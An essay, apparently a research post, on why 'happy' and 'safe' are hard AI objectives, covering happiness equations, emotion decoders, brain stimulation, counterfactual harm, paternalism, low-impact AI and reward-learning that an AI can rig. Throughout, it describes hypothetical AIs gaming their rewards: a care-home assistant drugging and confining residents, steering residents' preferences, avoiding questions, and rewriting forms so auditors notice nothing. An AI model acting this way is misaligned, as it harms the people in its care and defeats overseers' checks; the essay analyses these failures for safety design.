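The result has replicated well in gambling games. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18,420 people who played on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that another team mostly confirmed the findings in 2021. But players in these experiments saw the true odds on the screen, and the calculations above assume that false expectations work in the same way as accurate ones.

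The equation also changes with the task. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. They could see the prize for each car but had to learn from experience which was more likely to win. Their happiness depended on whether they won and how likely they had thought a win was, and much less on the size of the prize. An AI optimising this version of the equation could keep giving people surprising but nearly worthless wins.

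Negative expectations can also reduce people's pleasure and increase activity in a brain network associated with pain, as *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation* found. In *The importance of context*, by contrast, people who had been facing intense pain rated a moderately painful stimulus as pleasant, and their skin responses and activity in pain-related brain regions fell. Perhaps low expectations help only when the outcome is clearly better than expected. In both experiments, the physical measures changed in line with people's ratings, so an AI that manipulates expectations could skew brain scans as well as questionnaire answers.

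In the brain scans from Rutledge and colleagues' study, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, rose with the same wins and expectations that made people happier a little later. But when people were asked how happy they were, striatal activity at that moment was unrelated to their answers. An AI rewarded for striatal activity would be rewarded for giving people pleasant surprises. Activity in the right anterior insula did rise with people's answers when they were asked, but it was unrelated to how happy they were with their lives as a whole.

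### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike went further and defined happiness as a prediction error. Their definition applies to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error how to collect reward. They set aside whether such programs feel anything. If r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate of all future reward, and d is a discount factor slightly below 1, then

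happiness = r + d × V(after) − V(before)

The agent is happy when things turn out better than it expected, because it gets more reward now or learns that more is coming. An airline passenger who gets a free drink just as the engines fail is unhappy, because the terrible news outweighs the small reward.

Daswani and Leike proved that, under their definition of happiness, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Only luck can surprise such an agent, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. They connect this to adaptation, since people who get used to new circumstances also learn to predict them. But the result makes their definition a strange goal for an AI looking after people, because someone with a wonderful, predictable life would score no higher on average than someone with a miserable, predictable one.

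Under this definition, an agent can also be happy by being permanently pessimistic. Suppose d is 0.9, rewards are never negative, and someone fixes the agent's estimate at −10. Its happiness at each step is then r − 9 + 10 = r + 1, which is positive even when it receives no reward. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly, because it couldn't tell good prospects from bad ones.

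Under Daswani and Leike's definition, however, frightening an agent and then relieving it does not increase its total happiness. If you discount the agent's happiness at each step by d and add it up over a long life, every estimate except the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the discounted reward the agent received minus its initial estimate. A false alarm therefore lowers happiness by as much as lifting the alarm restores. With Rutledge's weights, by contrast, an alarm that lowers expectations by one unit lowers happiness by 0.35, and lifting it raises happiness by 0.80. To cheat Daswani and Leike's definition, an AI would have to keep expectations low from the start, or lower them without the agent registering bad news.

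Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the phone data, where its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a model that only added up recent rewards. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive because expected rewards in the phone game were close to zero, which makes a reward and a prediction error almost the same. Better evidence comes from a laboratory version in which Rutledge and colleagues hid half the results of the gambles. Hiding them made it possible to separate the effects of rewards and expectations, and higher expectations made people less happy once they saw the result.

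### Reading feelings from brain activity

*Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes a meta-analysis in which pleasant and unpleasant feelings mostly involved the same brain regions, including the amygdala and the ventral striatum. The meta-analysis found little support for the idea that one region is active when people feel good and quiet when they feel bad. Researchers therefore train statistical models, called decoders, to recognise patterns of activity across many regions.

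In *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, Ke, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to decode arousal (how stirred up someone is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant she feels) from brain scans of people watching an episode of *Sherlock* or *Friday Night Lights*. They had 120 other people rate their own feelings as they watched. They then tested each decoder on different people watching something else. The table gives the average correlation between the decoder's predictions and the ratings.

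| Trained on | Tested on | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sherlock* | *Friday Night Lights* | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| *Friday Night Lights* | *Sherlock* | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Both | *Merlin* | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Both | *North by Northwest* | 0.23 | −0.14 |

A correlation of 0.27 means the decoder explains about 7% of the variation. Averaging the predictions for everyone who watched the same film worked much better, with correlations of 0.58 for *Merlin* and 0.65 for *North by Northwest*. Like self-report, the method is more reliable for groups than for individuals. But it measures arousal, which is the wrong goal for an AI because terror would meet it as well as joy would. A hedonist needs to measure valence, and the decoders for that didn't work at all on new films, even though viewers agreed about valence as much as they did about arousal.

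Other studies have measured valence more successfully. Kim, Lux and colleagues (2024), in *Brain decoding of spontaneous thought*, trained a decoder on 49 people who read personal stories in a scanner, and used it to predict the valence of other people's thoughts. *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect* identified a brain pattern common to the unpleasantness of pain, harsh sounds and disturbing pictures. A decoder in *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* detected negative emotional experience in 33 people it had not been trained on. So scans can often show that someone in a laboratory is having an unpleasant experience, but they can't yet track how pleasant an ordinary day is minute by minute.

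An AI in a care home couldn't keep residents in a scanner, so it would more plausibly use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through a cap of electrodes. Studies often report high accuracy for EEG decoders tested on people whose data wasn't used in training. *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (2026) reports 93% accuracy on SEED, a standard set of recordings of people watching film clips, but only 67% on another set, DREAMER.

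In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) found that some of this accuracy has nothing to do with emotion. The researchers who built the SEED dataset gave each clip a label such as "positive", and everyone watched the same clips. A decoder can therefore get the label right by recognising the clip from brain activity, whatever the viewer felt. When Xu and Plataniotis tested three published decoders on unseen clips as well as unseen people, accuracy fell by 2 to 44 percentage points, after a correction for bias in the test. One decoder's accuracy at distinguishing positive from negative clips fell from 82% to 61%, when guessing would have given 50%.

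This would matter more if an AI were trained on such a decoder's output. If the AI could choose what people watch, it would be rewarded for playing whichever clip the decoder had learned to label "positive", even to someone who had come to hate it.

### Calibrated against people's answers

These decoders nearly always learn to recognize pleasant feelings from people's reports. Ke and colleagues used ratings from people who were not scanned. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* trained its decoder on standard ratings of 60 pictures. This suggests a simple argument against brain measures, that they can't be more accurate than the self-reports used to calibrate them.

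The argument is wrong when stated that strongly. Random errors in people's answers tend to cancel out over a large training set, so a good decoder could in principle track someone's feelings better than a single one of her answers. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out, so a decoder trained on the answers people gave after Gallup's political questions would produce readings that are too low for everyone.

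Early thermometers had a similar problem, since the first evidence that they measured heat was that their readings matched what people felt. We now trust thermometers over touch because different thermometers give matching readings and physics explains why they work. Neuroscientists have no comparable theory of pleasure. If a woman says she is content but the decoder classifies her as miserable, they have no third instrument to check which is right, and usually have to collect more reports.

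One advantage of a decoder is that later changes in how people use the answer scale can't affect it, provided the designer trains it before the AI is switched on and doesn't change it afterwards. If a woman's own rating recovers after a disabling accident but the decoder's reading stays low, she may be using the scale differently. But the accident and her recovery may also have changed how her feelings show up in her brain, and the obvious way to check is to ask her, which relies on self-report again.

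### The patient who asked to be happier

An AI could also act directly on the person's brain instead of changing her life. Doctors have already faced a version of this problem with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed one case in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it.

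The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
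| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, at which his happiness and anxiety were roughly normal. The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the next few weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people need room for their mood to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The man accepted this, came to a few check-ups, and then stopped coming.

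Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors don't have to raise stimulation above a therapeutic level just because a patient wants it, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. They saw nothing intrinsically wrong with using stimulation to make people happier, but objected that nobody had shown it to be beneficial, that a higher setting can turn a good mood into mania, and that the treatment is expensive. The pacemaker comparison is their weakest argument, because patients know how they feel but can't feel what heart rhythm they need.

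An AI maximising the patient's reported happiness would have chosen 4 volts, even if it also tried to minimise his anxiety, since 4 volts gave the best possible score on both. Adding a brain measure as a check wouldn't have helped, because the current presumably changed his brain activity, feelings and answers together. Comparing measures may reveal a discrepancy when an AI flatters someone or hides a letter from her, but here there might be no discrepancy to find.

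### Easier to drive than a life is to improve

The case supports the worry that an AI could raise a brain measure more easily than it could improve someone's life. Two extra volts took the man from 3 to 10 in a single session, which few friendships or jobs could do. But he already had the electrodes, and the system and the operation cost between $70,000 and $120,000, according to Nautilus. For most people, it would be cheaper for an AI to arrange a visit from a friend. Once someone has the implant, the next increase in happiness costs little more than battery power. Unlike a chatbot, an AI that runs a hospital or a care home might have access to both electrodes and drugs.

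Doctors disagree about the risks of direct brain stimulation. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered it for depression, says her job is to bring patients from minus 10 to zero, and expects people whose reward system is stimulated to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, part of that system, replies that he has never seen mild mania in these patients. Their worst reaction to too much current was a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

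Mayberg's fear has at least one precedent. In 1986, doctors described a woman who had been given an electrode for chronic pain and a device to control it. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button, neglecting her family and her hygiene, until she had an open sore on her finger. People can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it, so her constant pressing doesn't prove that she felt intense pleasure, and an AI that counted button presses couldn't tell whether she still enjoyed the stimulation.

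Brain stimulation can also produce smiles, the sign of happiness that Hibbard's machines were supposed to look for. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient in whom current near the nucleus accumbens caused both smiling and euphoria. According to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, such smiles might help doctors choose the right electrode contact and current, though nobody knows how well they predict recovery. Schermer, in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a patient with obsessive–compulsive disorder who was very happy with her stimulation even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms, so a doctor judging by her smile would have wrongly concluded that the treatment had worked.

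Engineers may eventually combine the decoder and the electrode in one device. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* trained decoders on electrode recordings from eight people with severe depression as they looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures. It suggests that future implants could adjust their current to a patient's mood. This could greatly help someone whose depression comes and goes. But if the device were designed only to maximise the decoder's reading, it could do so without anything in her life getting better. It would need a limit like the one Synofzik set at 3 volts, and the designer couldn't work out where to set it from her answers or her brain activity.

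## Adding "safe" to the goal

"Safe" looks easier to specify than "happy", because a death or a broken hip is easier to verify than a feeling. A person is safe to the extent that she is unlikely to suffer serious harm. To turn this into a target, a designer has to decide which harms count, over what period and against what baseline to measure them, and whether to include risks that people choose for themselves.

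The care-home assistant's behaviour depends on all of these decisions. If only death and injury count as harm, it can lock the doors without lowering its score, but not if loneliness and loss of freedom count too. It can prevent falls over the next month by keeping a frail resident in her chair, but if it plans for the next year, it has to allow for her legs getting weaker. If chosen risks count like any others, it has to stop her from walking to the shops on an icy morning, even if she fully understands the danger.

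### Harm compared with what?

On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this into a formula an AI could use. The formula compares how well off a person is with how well off she would have been under a default action, and counts any shortfall as harm.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, but half of the patients whom B kills would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, B therefore harms 10% of patients and A harms nobody. Doctors prefer A, but an AI that only counts survivors would rate them equally. Richens and colleagues make the AI prefer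 A by subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from each treatment's score.

How much harm an assistant does depends on the default we compare it with. Suppose a resident falls at night and the assistant does nothing. Compared with having no assistant, it hasn't harmed her, but compared with a competent night nurse, it has harmed her badly. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) treat several disputes about harm as disagreements about the default. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. Both sides agree that a human would probably have saved him. The hospital argues that the AI is more accurate overall, so we should compare his death only with what could have happened under the policy of using it.

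A simple comparison also fails when someone would have suffered the same harm anyway. If a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it, the refugees end up no worse off, but the drone has surely harmed them. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases by adding a formal test of what caused the outcome. They quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent ones.

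Computer scientists have mostly kept the comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still defines harm relative to a baseline decision, and suggests that observers could estimate from an AI's behaviour how much harm it expects to cause. That would help a designer check whether the AI's idea of harm matches hers.

### Three ways to combine safety with happiness

Suppose a woman living freely scores 7 out of 10 for happiness and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. If the AI confined her to a well-run ward, she would score 5 and her chance of dying would fall to 1 in 5,000. One way to choose is a weighted sum, which multiplies the risk of death by a weight w and subtracts the result from happiness:

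Freedom = 7 − 0.001w

Confinement = 5 − 0.0002w

The totals are equal when 0.0008w = 2, which gives w = 2,500. Freedom wins below that weight and confinement wins above it.

A weight of 2,500 is very high. If the woman has 50 years left at 7 points a year, she has 350 points of happiness ahead of her, so this weight makes her death count as about seven times worse than losing all of them. At a weight of 350, freedom scores well above confinement, 6.65 to 4.93. If the happiness scores are accurate, a designer would have to be extremely protective to end up with an AI that locks people in.

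The designer could instead set a hard limit on risk and have the AI choose the happiest life within it. A limit of 1 in 500 a year permits both lives, so the woman stays free. A limit of 1 in 2,000 permits only confinement, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits neither, which leaves the AI without instructions. The result also depends on the period the limit covers. Over 50 years, her risk of death adds up to about 4.9% if she is free and 1% if she is confined, so a limit of 2% over 50 years would confine her even though a limit of 1 in 500 a year would not. A hard limit also gives the AI no reason to reduce risks already within it. With the limit at 1 in 500, the AI would nearly double her risk of death to raise her happiness by a hundredth of a point.

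Under strict priority for safety, the AI always picks the safest option and uses happiness only to break ties. It would confine the woman even if doing so lowered her risk by only one in a billion. The medical principle "first, do no harm" similarly puts a doctor's duty not to harm patients above the duty to benefit them, but it restrains what doctors do and doesn't tell them to remove every danger from their patients' lives. Asimov's first law goes further, because it also covers harm through inaction. An AI that gave strict priority only to not causing harm could hardly do anything, since even arranging a visit from a friend might give the woman the flu.

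The weighted sum is the most sensible of these rules, because a small gain in safety can't outweigh a large loss of happiness unless the weight is extreme. But this rule depends entirely on the happiness score.

### When the AI can also raise the score

Now suppose the AI can give the confined woman a drug that raises her score to 9. Confinement then beats freedom by

(9 − 0.0002w) − (7 − 0.001w) = 2 + 0.0008w

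This is positive at every weight, including zero. The AI could also drug her and leave her free, but if both lives score 9, it would still confine her at any weight above zero because confinement is safer.

| Rule | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Freedom if the weight is below 2,500 | Confinement at every weight |
| Hard limit of 1 in 500 a year | Freedom | Confinement |
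| Strict priority for safety | Confinement | Confinement |

Her unhappiness was the only thing that counted against confining her, and the drug removes it. Adding Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm wouldn't help if the AI judged how well off she was by the same score. Confinement alone leaves her 2 points below the default of a free life, which counts as harm, but the drug puts her 2 points above it, so the penalty doesn't apply. A manager would see happiness rising and deaths falling, and might notice the problem only by checking something else, such as how often residents leave the building.

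Jack Williamson described this failure in "With Folded Hands", a story in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947). Its main character, Underhill, sells household androids in a small town. Robots called humanoids arrive from another planet with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They explain that they exist to ensure people's "safety and happiness", so people no longer need to look after themselves. They take over Underhill's business, and one tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings.

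Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that this motto covers much the same ground as Asimov's laws. The humanoids follow it faithfully, and people find their protection unbearable. The humanoids then operate on the brains of those who resist, removing the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. One patient is their inventor, who had been trying to destroy them. He wakes up with no memory of his past and says he is happy. In terms of the example above, protection lowered his score to 5 and surgery raised it to 9.

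### Overruling a risky choice

The humanoids are an extreme case of paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. Some paternalism seems harmless or even obligatory, so a designer needs to decide when the AI may overrule someone who wants to take a risk.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a sane adult only to protect other people. He thought that if something would make a man happier, that is a good reason to persuade him to do it, but not to compel him. In his example, if a man is about to cross a bridge that we know is unsafe and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious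 or too distracted to think clearly.

The Encyclopedia calls a closely related position soft paternalism. A soft paternalist would stop the man only long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge and is acting voluntarily. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. By Mill's standard, the care-home assistant should tell the resident about the ice and then open the door.

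If an AI earns reward whenever people stay indoors, even its warnings can be unreliable, because it gains by exaggerating the danger of going out. Mill saw a similar problem with people who profit from the advice they give, such as keepers of gambling houses, and wasn't sure how far society should tolerate them.

People might also agree to be confined. In Williamson's story, the humanoids offer every home a free trial and expect most people to gladly sign over their property afterwards. Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. By the same reasoning, an AI could refuse a person who asked it to confine and drug her permanently.

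Philosophers have since become more sympathetic to paternalism, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Paternalism* describes a growing consensus in its favour. Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2012), argues that people reason too badly for education and incentives to protect them, and that governments should ban cigarettes outright. If someone is about to drink antifreeze and won't believe your warning, you should grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary mistakes are like this one, and that the only test for intervening is whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

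Pope also defends hard paternalism, but only when seven conditions hold. He quotes Jonathan Glover's view that stronger pressure is justified once persuasion has failed and the risks are far out of proportion to the benefits. This standard would cover the antifreeze example but probably not the walk to the shops.

Conly's argument is much weaker when an AI does the intervening. One major drawback she weighs is how people feel about the interference, and an AI that can change their feelings can remove it. She also denies that paternalism would justify autocratic rule, because everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning and no group is fit to rule the rest. An AI might not share those weaknesses. When Underhill complains that the humanoids do everything better than people, one replies that of course they are superior.

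Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defends intervention whenever it serves a person's best interests overall and wrongs nobody else. In a review of the book, Cohen describes Hanna's argument against the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let motorcyclists choose whether to wear helmets but require them to take a safety course first. Hanna objects that a compulsory course also restricts people for their own good, so Feinberg can't consistently accept the course and reject all hard paternalism. Cohen replies that a reasonable person may want the freedom to fail, because making her own choices and living with the results is part of her idea of a good life.

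Hanna is right that the course involves compulsion, but the compulsion ends when the course does. Afterwards, the rider can still refuse a helmet and complain about having had to attend. Someone whom an AI has confined and drugged can do neither. This is a good reason for a designer to limit an AI to brief, reversible interventions, even if they would trust an elected government with more. The time limit is important because, as Conly points out, there is no agreed line between being informed and "sort of" knowing the facts. An AI that could detain people until they fully appreciated a danger might therefore never let them go.

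### Low impact instead of a list of harms

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to make AI safe without listing harms. A list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful, from "don't kill anyone" to "don't imprison people" and "don't cause a loss of happiness", and the designer may forget something. They would instead give the AI a limited task and penalise it for changing the world in any important way:

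U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets the size of the penalty. They cap u so that an enormous gain on the task can't outweigh the penalty for a huge impact. To measure impact, they compare the world with one in which nobody managed to turn the AI on.

One version of R uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is in a world with the AI and in a world without it, and R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any combination. The idea is that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of these facts, so the designer doesn't need to define them perfectly.

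This would probably stop an AI from confining a whole country, but not from drugging one care-home resident, which would barely affect the air pressure in Dhaka. Another version of R measures whether the AI makes much difference to any of a wide range of things people might care about. That could protect the resident, but only if the range included her interests, so part of the problem of listing harms returns.

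The main difficulty is that every action has some impact, so there may be no value of μ, the weight on the impact penalty, at which the AI is both useful and safe. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI starts to help. They warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

| Action | u | R | U at μ = 3 | U at μ = 1.9 | U at μ = 1 |
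|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit handrails | 6 | 4 | −6 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Keep everyone in bed | 10 | 5 | −5 | 0.5 | 5 |

No value of μ makes the assistant fit handrails, because it does nothing when μ is above 2 and keeps everyone in bed when μ is below 2. If handrails had an impact of only 1, any μ between 1 and 6 would work. But Armstrong and Levinstein give a reason to expect the higher figure. News that a powerful AI had done anything might spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI, so even a modest visible action could have a large impact.

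They suggest exempting the effects the designer wants. For example, the AI could send a message whose contents don't count towards R, although the message might then be dangerous. They also describe two AIs that each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each acts as if the other is switched off, so each expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low, but together they deflect the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can observe that the other is on, which would be hard to arrange for robots working in the same care home.

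An exemption is especially risky when the task is to make people happy, because the designer would have to exempt changes in a resident's happiness from the penalty. The exemption would cover changes caused by a dose of the drug as well as those caused by a visit from a friend, unless it distinguished between the two.

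## Stopping the AI from steering what it learns

Designers who can't write down what people want often have an AI learn it by asking people. If the AI is already acting on what it learns, it has a reason to prefer some answers to others. Suppose the care-home assistant doesn't know whether a resident would like more visits or more television. Television is much easier to supply, so the assistant does better if she says television, and it may be able to get her to say that. In one formal sense, "uninfluenced" means that the AI can't steer what it learns in this way. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out what that requires in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

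### Which parent to ask

The main example is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles whether the child's goal is to be a banker or a doctor. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. A child who only wants as much reward as possible would rather hear "banker". Whether the child can influence the answer depends on what the parents would say.

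| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

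A learning process here is a rule that takes the AI's complete history h, meaning everything it has done and observed, and gives a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R. The AI's policy π, its plan for what to do in each situation, affects which histories are likely. The average result of following a policy is

E(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R

summed over all histories and reward functions. The process is unriggable if E(π) is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far, and riggable if it isn't. In the top two rows, asking either parent gives an even mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions. In the bottom row, the child picks a career by picking a parent.

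A process is uninfluenceable if a fact outside the AI's control settles which reward function is right, and the AI's history matters only as evidence about that fact. If μ stands for a possible world, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

summed over the possible worlds. The AI's actions can change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function goes with μ. When the parents agree, asking either of them reveals what they agree on.

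When the parents answer independently, no such fact exists. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say, so P(banker | μ) must be 1. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so P(banker | μ) must also be 0.

### Giving up reward for certain

Now suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1 whichever career turns out to be the goal.

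| Action | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal | Reward the child ends up counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either goal, but the child asks the mother because asking her makes banking the goal, and 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an AI with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward like this. They also proved that every riggable process would lead to such a loss under some assignment of rewards to the possible lessons.

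Unriggable processes have a different weakness, which a chess example illustrates. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The AI still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

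Something similar could happen in a care home. Suppose half the residents want company but live alone at the end of a corridor, and the other half want quiet but live beside the kitchen. Before it knows which kind of resident is filling in a form, the assistant could set the form to record the opposite of what she ticks. Each resident is still equally likely to be recorded as wanting company or quiet, so an auditor who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong. But according to the forms, every resident already has what she wants, so the assistant has nothing to do.

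An unriggable process can also stop being unriggable when the AI learns more. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong (2021) imagines that the child finds one parent's diary. If the diary raises the chance that the mother will say "banker" from 50% to 80%, while the chance that the father will say it stays at 50%, the child can now gain by asking the mother. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would change the child's expectations about both of them equally.

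New abilities can have the same effect. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong describes a bot that earns reward for admitting forum users who know a password. As long as the bot only checks what users type, it can't affect who knows the password. If its designers let it message users to ask for the password, it can use those messages to tell them what to type.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

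Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a twelve-square grid version of the career example. The agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square. One step north of the start is money, which gives a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and one step south is a stethoscope, which gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent has asked someone, its learning process assigns the two goals equal probability. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared the standard agent with a repaired one that acts on what she would say if asked.

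| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it counts | True reward | Repaired agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the agent already knows from training what the mother will say, but its goal doesn't become banking until she says it. It therefore walks to her and back, and loses an extra 0.4. In the middle row, asking would make medicine the goal, and the agent could then earn at most 1. By not asking, it keeps an even mixture of the two goals, under which the money counts as 5. In the bottom row, the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent gets −0.3 by the mother's standard.

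These results illustrate the definitions more than they test them, since the researchers measured true reward by the same standard they had built into the repaired agent. The middle row is still a useful warning, because a care-home assistant that expects a resident to ask for something difficult may earn the most reward by never asking what she wants. Her family could mistake this for respect for her privacy.

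### The reward that would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues explain their repair by comparing three instructions that designers could give a new AI. If they tell it to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write that reward itself. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been written in an hour's time if they had not switched the AI on. The AI can still put a note in the envelope, but the note gives it no information about what would have been there otherwise.

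This works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing, and defines

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

summed over histories. The right-hand side describes what the AI would have learned by following π₀ in world μ, so its actual behaviour can't change it.

To apply this to a happiness survey, the designer has to separate a resident's standards from her circumstances. If the assistant's score were the happiness she would have reported without it, nothing it did could change the score, and it would have no reason to help her. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that avoids this problem, in which the AI judges what actually happens by the reward function it would have had if it had not influenced that function. The survey could ask the resident to rate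 descriptions of possible weeks, and the assistant could score her actual week by the ratings she would have given if it had never been switched on.

| Kind of week | Her rating without the assistant | Her rating after months of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Her daughter visits | 8 | 6 |
| She watches television every day | 5 | 9 |

The assistant scores 9 under an ordinary survey if it persuades her to love television and then provides it. Under the counterfactual survey, television scores 5 no matter how much she has come to love it, while a visit scores 8, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading her.

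### Estimating an answer nobody gave

Once the assistant is on, nobody can observe the ratings in the middle column. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same problem when people compare chatbot answers. We learn someone's preferences only about the answers she saw, and have to infer her preferences about the rest. A designer could survey homes that have no assistant, but the results would be an average for similar people and may be wrong about any one resident.

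Everitt and colleagues think an AI can learn to estimate the counterfactual if people form their answers by stable processes that work the same way whether or not the AI is there. That is a strong condition for an assistant that talks to care home residents all day. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats Armstrong's construction as one of a family of similar repairs. It points out that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't identify the effects these repairs depend on. Further assumptions can make those effects identifiable, but they are easier to justify in a simulation than in a care home.

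A bad estimate may also bring the manipulation back. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a mobile game whose AI chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when they buy things. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive mace, she comes to overrate maces and buys one. To prevent this, the designers have the AI predict her purchases as if her opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. But watching the mace also teaches her how to use one. In the AI's data, overrating maces and knowing how to use them always go together, so it can predict purchases equally well from her knowledge alone. It therefore predicts that she would buy the mace even with her old opinion, and keeps choosing the same opponent.

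Armstrong and Gorman prefer counterfactuals about a random future event, which is independent of anything the AI does now. They doubt that the kind used in the 2020 paper, "what would have happened under another policy", is independent in this way. The researchers whose method they criticised replied that it removes only the AI's incentive to change people's opinions, and that opinions may still change as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the AI can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

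Farquhar and colleagues found such side effects in a simulated system that recommends articles. Removing the incentive to change users' interests slowed the change but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

### A life the AI did not touch

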